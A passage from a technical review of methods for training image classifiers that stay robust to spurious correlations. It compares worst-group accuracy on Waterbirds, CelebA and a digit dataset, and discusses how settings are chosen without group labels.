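$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-p)}{\epsilon p+(1-\epsilon)(1-p)} .$$

With $p=0.95$, this is 72% when $\epsilon=0.02$ but only 50% when $\epsilon=0.05$. The majority groups are so much larger that even a low error rate in them can put many of their examples in the hard part.

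On Waterbirds, the hard landbird output captured 82% of the landbirds on water, and the easy output captured 92% of the landbirds on land. At the same rates, the hard part of the training set would contain about 151 landbirds on water and possibly as many as 270 landbirds on land. On CelebA, the hard output for non-blond people captured 29% of the non-blond women. We expect some errors there because the mean for blond people has moved toward women.

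To justify separate outputs, Garg and colleagues use the comparison with two specialists described earlier. Their general lower bound for the advantage of the specialists over a single linear classifier, with $\sigma=1$, is

$$\Phi(-\sqrt C)-\Phi(-\sqrt{C+S}).$$

The gap is 14.6 points in the worked example and grows with $S$ toward a limit of $\Phi(-\sqrt C)$.

Four outputs can't close this gap in the running model, because the sample's group isn't given. Suppose each output scores a sample by its distance to one group mean. The closest mean then provides a guess at the group, but it has the right class exactly when $x_1$ has the right sign, so accuracy stays at 84.1% in every group.

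The method's worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. On a digit dataset, it reached 93.7%, compared with 93.9% for ordinary training. The simplicity assumption is weak on that dataset because the early network already classifies many of the minority digits correctly.

### Choosing settings without group labels

A method can avoid domain labels during training but still need them to choose its settings. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, notes that methods based on early errors must stop at the right epoch, which researchers typically choose with group-labelled validation data. Kumar instead trains the network to convergence, then applies a fixed perturbation to each training image and checks whether the prediction flips. Predictions flip far more often for images that the network fitted individually than for those that follow the shared rule.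 Rebalancing with the detected images raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels.

NSF and CHORD use the last epoch, so they don't need validation accuracy to choose a checkpoint. Zhao and colleagues choose CCDB's checkpoint by average validation accuracy, which rose and fell with worst-group accuracy in their experiments. But they use test accuracy in their ablation of the weight cap and the training fraction, which they present as guidance for these settings. The test labels may therefore have influenced the settings indirectly.

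Garg and colleagues replace true worst-group accuracy with an estimate based on the groups their model infers. They use this estimate to tune learning rates and other settings, choose checkpoints and decide when to stop splitting. During training, its rank correlation with true worst-group accuracy was 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.92 on CelebA, but only 0.43 on the digit dataset with weak simplicity bias, where the inferred groups are also least reliable.

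A balanced validation set can largely replace group labels. *POTER*, a method from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), normally uses a reference set with group labels. On Waterbirds it reached 90.9% with group labels and 89.3% when it used the whole validation set with only class labels and chose its settings by average accuracy. The paper attributes this to validation data that represent the test data. In a new application, someone would have to collect such data, and they would need to know the domains to make sure that every class appears equally often in each one.

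Group labels don't guarantee a good choice of model either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that validation accuracy averaged over groups became unreliable when the minority groups were very small. On one version of CelebA, using it to choose a model resulted in one that generalised worse than another candidate. Even the standard CelebA validation set contains only 182 blond men, so an accuracy of 85% on that group has a standard error of 2.6 points, which is larger than many of the differences between the methods above.
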